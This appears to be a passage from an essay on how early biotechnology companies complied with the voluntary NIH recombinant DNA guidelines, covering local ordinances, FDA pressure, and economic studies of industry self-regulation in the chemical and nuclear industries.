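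The announcement was only a statement of intent, and it probably led to nothing binding for at least three and a half years. Johnson's chronology, which runs to the end of June 1982, includes the announcement but no later FDA proposal or rule. She wrote that summer that the guidelines still did not cover research without federal funding. By then Lilly had submitted its insulin application.

A possible rule can affect a company that has to plan for it, even if the rule is never adopted. A drug firm applies for approval years after its first experiments, when it can no longer change the laboratory conditions under which it did them. Lilly applied 44 months after the insulin announcement. In 1979 nobody at the company could have known whether the FDA would want proof of compliance by 1982.

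Lilly's dates give a rough idea of how small a risk would have justified caution. The company waited about four months for its first large-scale permission. Suppose that ignoring the ten-litre limit might have led the FDA to reject the clinical trials, and that repeating them would have taken another 22 months, as long as Lilly took to get from its first trial to its application. Waiting was then worthwhile if Lilly put the chance of rejection above 4/22, or about 18%. If the wait delayed the project by only one month, because Lilly had other work to do in the meantime, a chance of about 5% would have been enough. The FDA may never have considered so harsh a response, but Lilly had many other drugs to bring to the agency, which gave it reason not to take the risk.

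Lilly made its first request to RAC in June 1979, six months after the notice. The timing fits worry about the FDA and the simpler explanation that Lilly was by then ready to make larger batches equally well. Both reasons may well have contributed, but it is impossible to tell how much each mattered without a memo from inside the company.

The FDA's influence was also limited to the products it regulated. It gave Genentech and Lilly a reason to keep their insulin work in order, but not a firm improving microbes to make industrial chemicals. The agency would also have learned little about the many experiments that never led to a drug application, so a company that was careful with its main product could still have been careless in its other work.

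### Liability and professional reputation

Companies also had to consider the risk of being sued if somebody got hurt. A firm that had ignored the NIH guidelines would have had a much harder time defending itself in court, even though it had broken no law, than one that could say it had taken the precautions the government's experts recommended. Insurers could have added to this pressure by asking about compliance before they offered cover.

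Fear of liability is a plausible motive, but there is little documentary evidence for it. The clearest statement of a similar worry is in Stanford's licensing plan, and that worry was about bad publicity, not damages. Liability was also a weaker threat than it sounds, because a worker or neighbour who fell ill would have had to show that the company's bacteria caused the illness. That would have been difficult while the hazard was still hypothetical, especially if nobody outside the company knew which organisms it was growing.

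The evidence that scientists cared about their reputations is somewhat better. Genentech and Biogen depended on people from universities, many of whom had colleagues bound by the guidelines. Reimers noted that Boyer and Cohen did not want licensing to reflect badly on them as scientists. After the criticism at MIT, Cohen told Reimers he would not object if the university abandoned the patent. A scientist that sensitive to his colleagues' opinion would probably have been reluctant to advise a company that openly ignored the guidelines.

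These attitudes did not always favour strict compliance. Boyer's laboratory seemed casual about the rules, and a young scientist from a laboratory like it might have taken that attitude to a company. The UCSF group's behaviour suggests that professional opinion was probably better at preventing an obviously dangerous experiment than at making people wait for a certificate. It also depended on other scientists finding out about a breach. S. 1217 would have helped by protecting employees who reported one. Without it, they had to rely on whatever protection other laws gave.

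### Was compliance voluntary?

Compliance was legally voluntary, except for firms that received federal money or were subject to local rules. It is harder to say whether companies complied freely, because the federal pressure on them and the cost of complying changed at roughly the same time.

| Years | Cost of following the guidelines | Main federal pressure | Best evidence of company conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
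| 1976 to 1978 | High for natural human genes and for work that needed new hosts or vectors | Bills in Congress | Genentech used synthetic genes, but there was no register of companies |
| 1979 to 1980 | Falling in the laboratory, still considerable for large cultures | The FDA's control over drug sales | Lilly asked NIH for permission to use larger volumes |
| 1981 to 1983 | Low for most research in K-12 | Mostly the FDA's control over drug sales | 51 companies had registered committees by the summer of 1983 |

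The registrations were probably the most voluntary of these choices, since the bills of 1977 and 1978 had failed and many of the firms had no drug near approval. They were also the least burdensome. Lilly's applications demanded more of the company, but Lilly had to consider the FDA. Firms had the strongest reason to satisfy Congress in the first period, when the guidelines could have delayed a company by months, but there is the least evidence of what they did then.

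So the federal evidence includes no clear case of a company making a large sacrifice when it had nothing to fear from the government. Compliance was legally voluntary, but "unforced" would be too strong for drug makers, and for anyone who followed the guidelines in 1977 with Congress in mind. Some of these firms' scientists had agreed to hold back in 1974, before there were any bills or guidelines, and may have stayed careful for the same reasons, so we can't conclude that the pressure explains everything.

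## Places with and without binding local rules

Congress never made the NIH guidelines binding on companies, but several cities did. Their laws covered private work regardless of who funded it, which allows a comparison between firms that had to follow the guidelines and firms that could choose. The comparison is imperfect because a company that disliked a city's law could rent a building in the next town.

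### How Cambridge made the guidelines law

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. A newspaper story about the dispute reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had spent years picking fights with the university. According to Scheffler, Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat recombinant DNA as a public health problem in a crowded city. This mattered legally because Massachusetts towns could already stop activities that might injure public health, so Cambridge could regulate the research without funding it.

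The council declared a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Krimsky, who later joined RAC. It adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines in all recombinant DNA experiments in the city. It also added some rules of its own:

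- P3 experiments needed a host and vector of at least EK2 standard, and anything more hazardous was forbidden;
- laboratories had to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics;
- they had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines;
- they had to investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city.

A new city biohazards committee would review every proposal, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations. Each institution's own committee was to include a technician and at least one community representative, whom a city health board would approve. Under the voluntary scheme that NIH opened in 1980, by contrast, a company picked its committee's outside members itself.

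The fine for a violation was $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year, which a well-funded company could have paid. But the city's health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

Cambridge's ordinance adopted future NIH amendments automatically, with one exception. If NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level than it had set in June 1976, the city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

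For its first three years the ordinance mainly affected universities, because Biogen, the first biotechnology company to choose Cambridge, did not approach the city until 1980. Harvard and MIT already had to follow the guidelines to keep their grants, so their scientists complained about the requirements the ordinance added. Baltimore, who worked at MIT, wrote to his provost that the city was preventing research that NIH allowed. Melvin Chalfen, the health commissioner, was not very sympathetic, and thought that scientists who lacked safe enough organisms had a good reason to create some.

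### The accidental repeal

In 1978 Cambridge passed another ordinance that repealed the DNA rules by mistake. The error was noticed only in 1980, when Biogen wrote to ask about a site in the city. By then the city's oversight had nearly collapsed. In the spring of 1979, the chair of the biohazards committee had reported that, because so many members had left, nobody would have the authority to enforce the rules.

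Scheffler's account of the repeal differs from *The Gene-Splicers Return* (McKibben, 1980), an October article in the Harvard student newspaper that still described the ordinance as current law. The two accounts are compatible if hardly anyone outside City Hall knew about the mistake.

The lapse of Cambridge's law is weak evidence about the effect of a binding rule. Scientists who believe a law is in force have the same reasons to obey it as if it were. Harvard and MIT also still had to satisfy NIH, and no biotechnology company had yet moved in. The lapse is better evidence about enforcement, because Cambridge had one of the strictest local DNA laws in the country and within about two years had lost both the law and most of the people who were supposed to apply it.

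### What Biogen accepted and refused

Biogen decided in January 1980 to open an American laboratory. One of its investors warned that Cambridge's committee would limit what the company could do and suggested neighbouring cities. Biogen told Cambridge that it merely preferred the city, but its internal papers suggest that it had few good alternatives. Its American scientific advisers wanted the laboratory close to Harvard or MIT. Its vice president for finance had found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden were uneasy about the work. He favoured Cambridge because the city had already been through its dispute over DNA, while nobody knew what the surrounding towns would do.

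In public, Biogen's lawyer, Kenneth Novack, praised Cambridge's "degree of predictability" and said the company already followed the rules the city required. An executive hinted that Biogen might take its 100 potential jobs elsewhere if the council made trouble. A lawyer asking a city for permission has reason to praise its laws, so Novack's remark alone proves little. The company's internal papers are more convincing, because in them managers gave the same reason to each other.

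The city manager revived the biohazards committee and told it not to obstruct the industry. The committee then worked with Biogen on a new ordinance, because the old one dealt with laboratory research and Biogen wanted to grow large cultures. Residents of East Cambridge, where the company planned to build, said at a hearing that they were frightened. The review board also learned that many nearby buildings had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which often leaked into basements. Nobody yet knew whether Biogen's waste would pass through those pipes, so it mattered whether the company kept its promise to sterilize the waste first.

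Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring of its workers, and fees to pay for both, but it refused to let the city reconsider its permit every year. The company was about to spend millions of dollars on a building, and a hostile council could have withdrawn the permit after the money was spent.

The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that companies doing large-scale work would have to help pay for a professional enforcement staff, provide health checks and give advance warning of riskier research. One councillor, Sandra Graham, supported tough enforcement because she did not think private industry could regulate itself. The newspaper also mentioned an annual "inspection and review" of large-scale facilities. According to Scheffler's account, this differed from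 the yearly review that Biogen had resisted, because an inspector would visit each year but Biogen would not have to win a public argument over its permit each time.

These terms were stricter than NIH's voluntary scheme, under which inspectors had no right to enter a company and companies paid nothing. About six months passed between the first news of Biogen's plan and the council's vote, while Lilly waited four months for its first large-scale permission. Biogen accepted these burdens in return for a permit it could rely on.

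Biogen still hoped for looser rules. In May 1981 its president, Robert Fildes, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Cities seek tight guidelines on genetic engineering*) that the risks were far smaller than scientists had first thought. He wanted NIH to relax its guidelines and Cambridge to follow by loosening its ordinance, which was then about a month old.

### The Genetics Institute's search for a site

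Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist, founded the Genetics Institute in 1980. The founders wanted a laboratory within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport, and late that year they chose a former silversmith's building in Somerville, just across the Cambridge line. Somerville had no recombinant DNA ordinance because it had no university laboratories doing recombinant DNA work. The company still needed the city's permission to convert the building.

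About 200 residents came to a hearing in January 1981. Ptashne told them that the company would follow any guidelines the city set, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law*. He planned only P1 and P2 experiments but saw no reason to rule out P3. After the hearing, the mayor and an alderman handed out a draft ordinance that would have required compliance with the NIH guidelines and banned both P3 and P4, whereas Cambridge banned only P4.

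The Genetics Institute withdrew within weeks. Mayor Eugene Brune told The Harvard Crimson (*DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation*) that company officials had found the limits on their future research too restrictive to make the move worthwhile. Alderman Francis Bakey said they had told him they could not win without his support. Scheffler puts more weight on the company's unwillingness to wait while Somerville decided what to allow. The company gave the newspaper no explanation, and all three reasons may be true. But if Brune was right, the company had promised to obey any rule and then withdrew over one that would not have stopped any of its planned experiments.

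It next tried Boston, which also had no ordinance. In April 1981 Brigham and Women's Hospital approved an 18-month lease, and The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Residents Blast DNA Research* described the angry hearing that followed. People in neighbouring Mission Hill were already organized, having spent years fighting local hospitals over a diesel power station. The hospital promised to write the NIH guidelines into the lease. That clause would have bound the company even if Boston passed no law, but the hospital would have had to enforce it against its own tenant.

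The residents wanted more than a promise in a lease, so they asked the city to monitor the sewers of every laboratory doing recombinant DNA work and to keep companies out until they fully complied with a new ordinance. University scientists replied that the proposed law duplicated federal rules. They did already have to follow those rules, but the Genetics Institute did not. In July 1981 the council adopted rules close to Cambridge's. The company opened its Boston laboratory, but it had no room there for manufacturing, and in 1982 it settled in Cambridge.

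Scheffler uses this journey to show why firms came to prefer known rules. The Somerville part supports him, because uncertainty about the law helped drive the company away. The final move, to Cambridge, is weaker evidence, because Boston had similar rules by 1982 and the company did not have to leave to get a settled ordinance. It needed more space, and its founders still wanted to be near Harvard.

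### Genentech and Cetus avoid regulation

By May 1981 Waltham, Amherst, Princeton, Berkeley and Emeryville had local laws, and Maryland and New York had state rules. A Waltham councillor said his city wanted protection in case the federal guidelines suddenly disappeared. This was a reasonable worry that spring, when RAC was considering the proposal to make the guidelines voluntary for everyone. Fredrickson had considered the spread of local rules, which he called "Balkanization", one of the most serious threats of the period. Two Californian companies, however, used the differences between towns to avoid regulation.

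Genentech chose South San Francisco for its headquarters in 1978. Its general counsel later recalled, in an interview that Scheffler cites, that the company feared demands for regulation in other communities and that people in Berkeley were marching against cloning. *Choosing South City*, a Genentech company history, says instead that the site was close to Stanford, UCSF and the investors in Palo Alto, and that it lay in an industrial district well away from houses. A former Genentech manager said the distance from houses made friction with neighbours less likely. A company has little reason to advertise that it was avoiding regulation, so the lawyer's memory deserves some weight. The two accounts overlap, since an industrial district has few residents to protest or ask for an ordinance.

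Cetus faced a stricter law, an ordinance that the City of Berkeley passed in September 1977. Its stated purposes included covering private projects that NIH did not fund. Anyone starting recombinant DNA work needed a permit from the city council, and permits lasted at most a year. The table compares the ordinance's terms with those of Cambridge's two ordinances.

| Term | Cambridge, 1977 | Berkeley, 1977 | Cambridge, 1981 |
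|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | City committee reviewed each proposal | City council issued permits | Separate process for large-scale work |
| Renewal | None specified | Every year, or sooner | No yearly permit review |
| Inspection | Visits by the city committee | City inspectors could examine premises and records | Yearly, for large-scale facilities |
| Charge to the company | None specified | $100 for each permit | A share of the cost of enforcement staff |

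Berkeley also required applicants to describe every organism and procedure they planned to use, and its ordinance did not protect trade secrets. Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed, hoping that the city would not enforce them, according to a 1982 survey by Krimsky and two colleagues that Scheffler cites.

Cetus may have followed the guidelines in Emeryville anyway, and hoping for weak enforcement does not breach them. But Cetus does not seem to have been looking for the certainty of a binding rule. It may have acted differently from Biogen partly because the local laws differed. Berkeley had adopted yearly permits, which Biogen refused to accept in Cambridge three years later. Biogen might have avoided Berkeley too, and Cetus might have tolerated an ordinance like the one Cambridge passed in 1981.

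### Why banks and landlords cared about permits

Scheffler attributes the change in companies' attitudes mainly to the difficulty of financing laboratories. Venture capitalists wanted their money to pay for scientists rather than construction. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to any other use. A young biotechnology company therefore needed a landlord or a bank loan, but years of expected losses and a lack of collateral made it an unattractive borrower.

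Local opposition made loans for laboratories riskier, because if protests stopped a laboratory from opening, the lender could be left with an expensive building that nobody else wanted. An approved permit reduced this risk. Chalfen reported in 1990 that landlords and financial institutions were asking the Cambridge committee for documents showing that a firm had been through the city's approval process. A company that skipped the process could lose its lease or loan even if no city official caught it.

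David Clem, the landlord of one early laboratory building, had been a city councillor in 1976. Scheffler (2023), in *David Clem*, describes how he sharply questioned the scientists who wanted to do recombinant DNA research in a crowded city. In the 1980s he mortgaged his home to help finance a development near MIT and took biotechnology firms as tenants. One of them, Repligen, told the city committee in December 1985 that its business plan called for a working laboratory by 23 January, and the committee scheduled the final inspection for 21 January.

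Repligen had a strong reason to build its laboratory properly, because it had only two days to spare if the inspector found a fault. The same deadline would have made it awkward for the committee to fail the laboratory. A lender who asks for a permit learns that the city approved the building and the plans, but very little about how staff handle bacteria a year later. Such private enforcement was probably better at making companies apply for permits than at making them careful every day.

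Most of the evidence about lenders comes from the mid-1980s or later, when the guidelines exempted most common experiments, so it can't explain why companies said they complied in 1977.

A 1990 survey of Massachusetts biotechnology companies gives Scheffler's argument only partial support. Two-thirds of the companies worried that local regulation would be an obstacle. They wanted rules that worked smoothly, without harassment from an unduly worried public. The report containing the survey praised Cambridge because companies there trusted that the rules would not suddenly change. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, helped commission the report, so it is a good guide to what the industry wanted officials to hear. The survey answers suggest that firms preferred a known rule to an unknown one, but they do not show that firms would have turned down a town that could guarantee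 never to regulate them.

The council's later lobbying is better evidence for Scheffler, because it took money and effort. The council offered towns a model ordinance that followed the NIH guidelines and copied much of Cambridge's law. In 2009 it began rating Massachusetts communities from bronze to platinum, and the clearest way to reach platinum was to pass an ordinance like Cambridge's. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. But the model ordinance left decisions to local health boards instead of public hearings, so the industry was asking for a binding law that also gave residents fewer chances to object.

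Companies also had reason to think they would lose if they fought local rules in court. In the mid-1980s Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Cambridge, sued over a city ban that stopped it from handling toxic chemicals for the Department of Defense. The state's highest court sided with the city and held that local health authorities did not have to give reasons for such a rule. A biotechnology company that read the decision might well have concluded that it was better to help write a local ordinance than to sue over one.

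### Did binding rules change conduct or growth?

Cambridge's law clearly gave outsiders more access to companies than NIH had, but it is much less clear that laboratory workers there handled bacteria more carefully than those in South San Francisco. Biogen's 1982 spill happened under the binding ordinance, but a similar accident in a town without one might never have become public. A count of known breaches could therefore make Cambridge look worse because it was better supervised.

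The city also had a growing financial interest in keeping its companies. In 1980 Massachusetts voters limited property taxes, and Cambridge had a large empty site in an area that had lost much of its manufacturing. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. Before the vote on the Genetics Institute's Cambridge site, Vellucci reportedly told the company's chief executive in private that he would "roast" him at the hearing but wanted the company to come. A city that needs a company's taxes may hesitate to close its laboratory, even if it clearly has the legal power to do so.

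The biotechnology industry grew both in places with binding local rules and in places without them. In 1982 the *New York Times* credited California's rapid early growth to rules less strict than those of Massachusetts towns. But in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*, the Cambridge health officials Lipson and Chalfen (2000) counted more than 40 firms doing recombinant DNA work in a city of about 100,000 people. According to Genentech's history, South San Francisco now has more than 200 life-science companies. The two counts cover different years and types of company, so they cannot show which approach was better for business, but they make it hard to argue that Cambridge's binding ordinance drove the industry out.

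The universities are a strong rival explanation for the growth of biotechnology in Cambridge. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who helped found Biogen, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Biotech Thrives in Cambridge* that the concentration of scientists made the city a natural choice and made recruiting easier. Scheffler also stresses access to the right people in MIT's *Kendall's Key Ingredient*. Biogen's internal papers cite both the universities and the local rules. The company needed to be near MIT or Harvard, and within that small area it preferred the city that had already settled its rules. This evidence doesn't show what Biogen would have done if an equally good university had been in a town with no prospect of regulation. Somerville somewhat resembled such a town until the Genetics Institute asked to move there.

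The evidence for either side comes mostly from Biogen, the Genetics Institute, Genentech and Cetus, and each company chose its location. A company that already intended to follow the guidelines would have minded Cambridge's law less than one that did not. So even if Cambridge firms complied better, part of the difference could come from which firms chose to locate there rather than from the law.

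### Britain's compulsory notification

In Britain the rule was national, so a company could not avoid it by moving to another town. Health and safety regulations introduced in 1978 required companies as well as universities to give notice of genetic manipulation work to the national workplace-safety regulator and to the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), a central committee that advised on precautions.

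The British duty to notify was stricter than any federal rule American companies faced, but the British containment rules were less detailed. Fredrickson noted that the Americans had written an extensive code, while the British started with minimum rules and let them develop case by case. A British company could therefore argue with GMAG about how much containment a project needed, but it was legally required to report the project. An American company could look up the recommended containment in the NIH guidelines and then decide whether to tell anyone about its work.

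The biggest gap in the American evidence is the lack of a full list of companies doing recombinant DNA work. Compulsory notification would have filled it. A country that requires every firm to notify can compare its list with the firms it later finds doing the work. Notification would not prove that firms followed the advice they received.

It is difficult to say whether British companies complied better than American ones. A fair comparison would need the number of breaches among similar firms in both countries, and America's voluntary scheme was badly designed for counting breaches.

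Growth is also hard to compare, because British and American firms differed in more than regulation. They had different access to venture capital, home markets of different sizes and different government-funded research. If British biotechnology grew more slowly, any of these could be the reason. But Britain's national oversight did not deter Gilbert from going to Porton Down.

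## Economic models and studies of industry self-regulation

A few companies in a few towns can't show how firms generally behave when no law binds them. Economists have studied that question using models of what a firm gains by restraining itself, and statistics from industries with better records than early biotechnology. The chemical industry is especially useful to study because, since 1987, American factories have had to report their toxic emissions whether or not they joined the industry's voluntary programme.

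### Restraint that heads off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled voluntary restraint as a way to discourage the public from seeking a law. Firms first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether to organize, which takes time and money because they have to learn about the issue, find allies and lobby. If they do, they and the firms compete to influence the binding rule that the government sets. Firms foresee this and restrain themselves just enough that organizing is not worthwhile for consumers.

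Suppose, for illustration, that a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign certain to win it would cost 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If firms voluntarily supply restraint worth 6, the law would add only 4, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so nobody has a reason to start one. The public is as well off as if it had campaigned and won, and the firms avoid the stricter rule. If a campaign cost 12, the firms could avoid the law without doing anything.

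The model of Maxwell and colleagues borrows from theories of how a company keeps a competitor out of its market. In those theories, the company usually makes entry less profitable for the competitor, for example by building more capacity than it needs. Firms in the model instead deter their opponents by making them better off.

In early 1977 it was fairly easy to campaign for a recombinant DNA law, because Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Defense Fund were already involved and Kennedy's bill was in print. By 1980 the bills had died and campaigners would have had to start again, so under this model firms needed to offer less voluntary compliance. The model leaves out the help companies got from university scientists, who did much of the lobbying that stopped the bills.

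Maxwell and colleagues tested their idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to release less. The stand-in is imperfect, because people who join conservation groups are also customers, neighbours and employees, and a firm might cut its emissions to please them without thinking about lawmakers. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other motives from earlier research, including avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and frequent inspections. A firm may also hope that its restraint will lead to stricter standards that hurt its rivals more than itself.

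Governments also run voluntary programmes that offer firms technical help and good publicity for meeting certain goals. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that these programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax, whereas economists had tended to treat them as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. NIH's voluntary scheme of January 1980 looks more like Lyon's weak tool than like pre-emption, because it came after the main bills had failed and so can't have stopped them.

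### Free riding and the cost of compliance

If careful behaviour by the industry prevents a law, every firm benefits, including the careless ones. Each firm is so tempted to leave the precautions to the others, which economists call free riding. Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, notes that a firm can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. Codes have nevertheless appeared in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

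A simple condition captures one firm's choice. Let *c* be its cost of complying, *L* its loss if a law passes, and Δ*p* the added chance of a law if this firm defects. Let *b* be whatever the firm gains privately from complying, such as fewer accidents or easier recruitment. The firm complies if

*c* < Δ*p* × *L* + *b*.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. With *L* = 30, Δ*p* = 0.05 and *b* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 30 + 1 = 2.5, so the firm complies if the cost is 2 but not if it is 10.

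Suppose there are ten such firms, each facing a cost of 10, and that their effects on the chance of a law add up. If all ten comply, the chance falls by 0.5, which saves each firm 15. With the private benefit of 1, each gains 16 for a cost of 10. But a firm deciding alone gains only 2.5 from its own compliance, so none of them comply, and all end up worse off than if they all had.

Large firms have a stronger reason to comply. In this example, a company that stood to lose 200 from a law would comply at any cost below 11, even if no other firm did. Lilly was closer to that position than a start-up was, because it had factories and an insulin business. The field also had few firms in 1977, so a scandal at one could have affected the prospects of all.

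The effect of a breach on the chance of a law depends partly on how likely the breach is to become known. A Δ*p* of 0.05 could mean that one breach in four becomes known and that a known breach raises the chance of a law by 20 percentage points. The UCSF case suggests that a known breach had a smaller effect by late 1977, because the Senate's majority leader set Kennedy's bill aside only weeks after *Science* reported the breach. Firms could not have known this in the spring, and a breach at a company might have angered Congress more than one at a university. But a firm watching events that autumn had reason to worry less that a breach would lead to a law.

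An industry can try to solve the problem with penalties. If compliance costs the firm in the example 10, it will comply only when breaking the rules adds another 7.5 of expected loss. If the firm has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 30, which is as much as it would lose from the law itself. NIH had no penalty for companies that received no federal money.

### What the chemical industry's programme achieved

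The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

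Every member of the chemical industry association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but chose its own targets. The pollution code, for instance, called for continuing reductions without stating how large they should be. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association had not expelled any for falling short. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The NIH guidelines were much more specific about what a laboratory had to contain, but companies that followed them voluntarily faced no more outside checking than the chemical firms.

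King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the Responsible Care programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit. They scored each facility on the difference between its actual and expected emissions, so that a plant would not score badly just because it was large or made an inherently dirty product. They then averaged the scores for each firm.

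The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, and to pollute more than similar firms that stayed out. A heavy polluter has more to gain from the programme's advice, and from being able to tell a court or a regulator that it follows accepted practice. So joining a voluntary scheme is poor evidence that a firm is unusually careful. The same caution applies to the 51 biotechnology companies that had registered committees with NIH by 1983, since nobody knows how their laboratories compared with those of firms that did not register.

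King and Lenox then compared rates of improvement. Members improved by 0.045 less each year than similar non-members, on a scale where firms typically differed by about 0.8. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, but that method relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it can easily miss a real effect.

They also looked for signs that the programme had improved the whole industry's performance. After 1990, non-members' yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, against about 2 for members. Their estimates for individual facilities were more favourable to the programme, at about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. In both cases, non-members' progress sped up more. Perhaps the programme drew attention to them, or members had already made their easiest cuts. The models also explained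 less than 7% of the variation in relative improvement between firms, so much of it had other causes.

The hardest problem is that firms chose whether to join. If firms that find it difficult to cut pollution join to get help, members will improve slowly even if the programme works. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, partly by using conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether the firm would join. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure on Dow's plant in New Jersey could make the company more likely to join, but should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants that are in the programme because of pressure elsewhere in the firm still pollute more, the programme is more likely to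 be the cause. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads quickly between a firm's plants.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled three to four years of that decline. The earlier version, which covered fewer plants, found no average effect in most of its estimates and an increase of 7% to 9% in some. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

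The programme did much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

An accident destroys a firm's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas lawful pollution mostly harms other people. The firm's private benefit, *b* in the condition, is therefore much larger for preventing accidents than for cutting lawful pollution. This could explain why the same firms under the same programme improved on accidents but not on pollution.

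Some of the NIH guidelines had a similar private benefit. A sealed fermenter protects the workers and also keeps stray microbes from ruining an expensive batch. But a firm gained almost nothing by waiting for NIH to certify a plasmid, the requirement that the UCSF group violated. Companies probably followed the guidelines on equipment more reliably than those that required waiting, although nobody collected the data to check.

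Responsible Care is only one programme, and economists disagree about voluntary pollution cuts in general. Some find such programmes quite effective, while others find them useless or even counterproductive (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care began requiring certification by independent outsiders in 2005. The programme's poor results on pollution come from the years before that change.

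### Why nuclear operators police each other

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A presidential commission had recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. INPO has no legal authority, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explained to Congress. INPO sent teams to evaluate each plant about every 17 months, against standards stricter than the legal minimum set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

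INPO relied on more than goodwill. James Ellis, who used to run it, credited its effectiveness partly to numerical grades, pressure from other companies and the effect on insurance rates. The utilities' own insurance group received the evaluation reports. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority. Pressure from INPO can also lead to a plant shutdown, according to the same slides.

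INPO could also turn to the government. According to King and Lenox, it twice chose to show its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, judged INPO's self-regulation a success, and he later described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The threat of stricter rules was also real in the early years. According to the National Academies, the NRC considered such rules while the industry was organizing itself.

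Free riding was also less of a problem because there were few operators and regulation limited competition between them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which counted 26 utilities and 66 sites. The commission thought INPO served the industry's own interest, because a whole industry's reputation can depend on its worst performers. Good operation also pays for itself. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

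The evidence that INPO made plants safer is nevertheless weaker than its reputation suggests. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Plants might also have become safer because of the NRC, better equipment or the shock of the accident. GAO found that the NRC kept up its own inspections, but INPO's reports were confidential, which made it hard for the public to judge how strict the reports were. INPO's officials replied that utilities would be less candid if outsiders could read them.

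The system may also be hard to extend to newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Several others had not ruled it out, and one hoped to join that year. Meanwhile, the head of the NRC was justifying fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If self-regulation persuades a government to reduce its oversight, it can weaken the pressure that helped make self-regulation work.

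Lilly's position was more like a nuclear operator's than a typical chemical firm's, because it needed a regulator's permission to sell its product. Most small biotechnology companies had no comparable regulator to satisfy in their early research. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to revise the rules. NIH had a good procedure for revising the guidelines, but it never had impartial checks on companies, and the pressure from Congress had faded by 1980.

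### Why compliance lasted after 1980

The compliance condition gives a simple explanation for why companies kept following the guidelines. For the firm with *L* = 30 and *b* = 1, if the threat fades until Δ*p* is only 0.01, the right-hand side falls from 2.5 to 0.01 × 30 + 1 = 1.3. A firm that complied at a cost of 2 will now stop, unless relaxed rules bring its cost below 1.3. NIH relaxed the rules repeatedly between the end of 1978 and 1982, so costs could easily have fallen that far.

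Relaxing the guidelines probably also reduced *L*, because a law that copied them would have become less burdensome too. If *L* fell to 10, the firm would comply only at a cost below 1.1. This hardly matters for ordinary work in *E. coli* K-12, which NIH exempted in July 1981, because the cost of complying was close to zero. A firm would have complied whether it feared Congress, cared about safety or had not thought about the matter.

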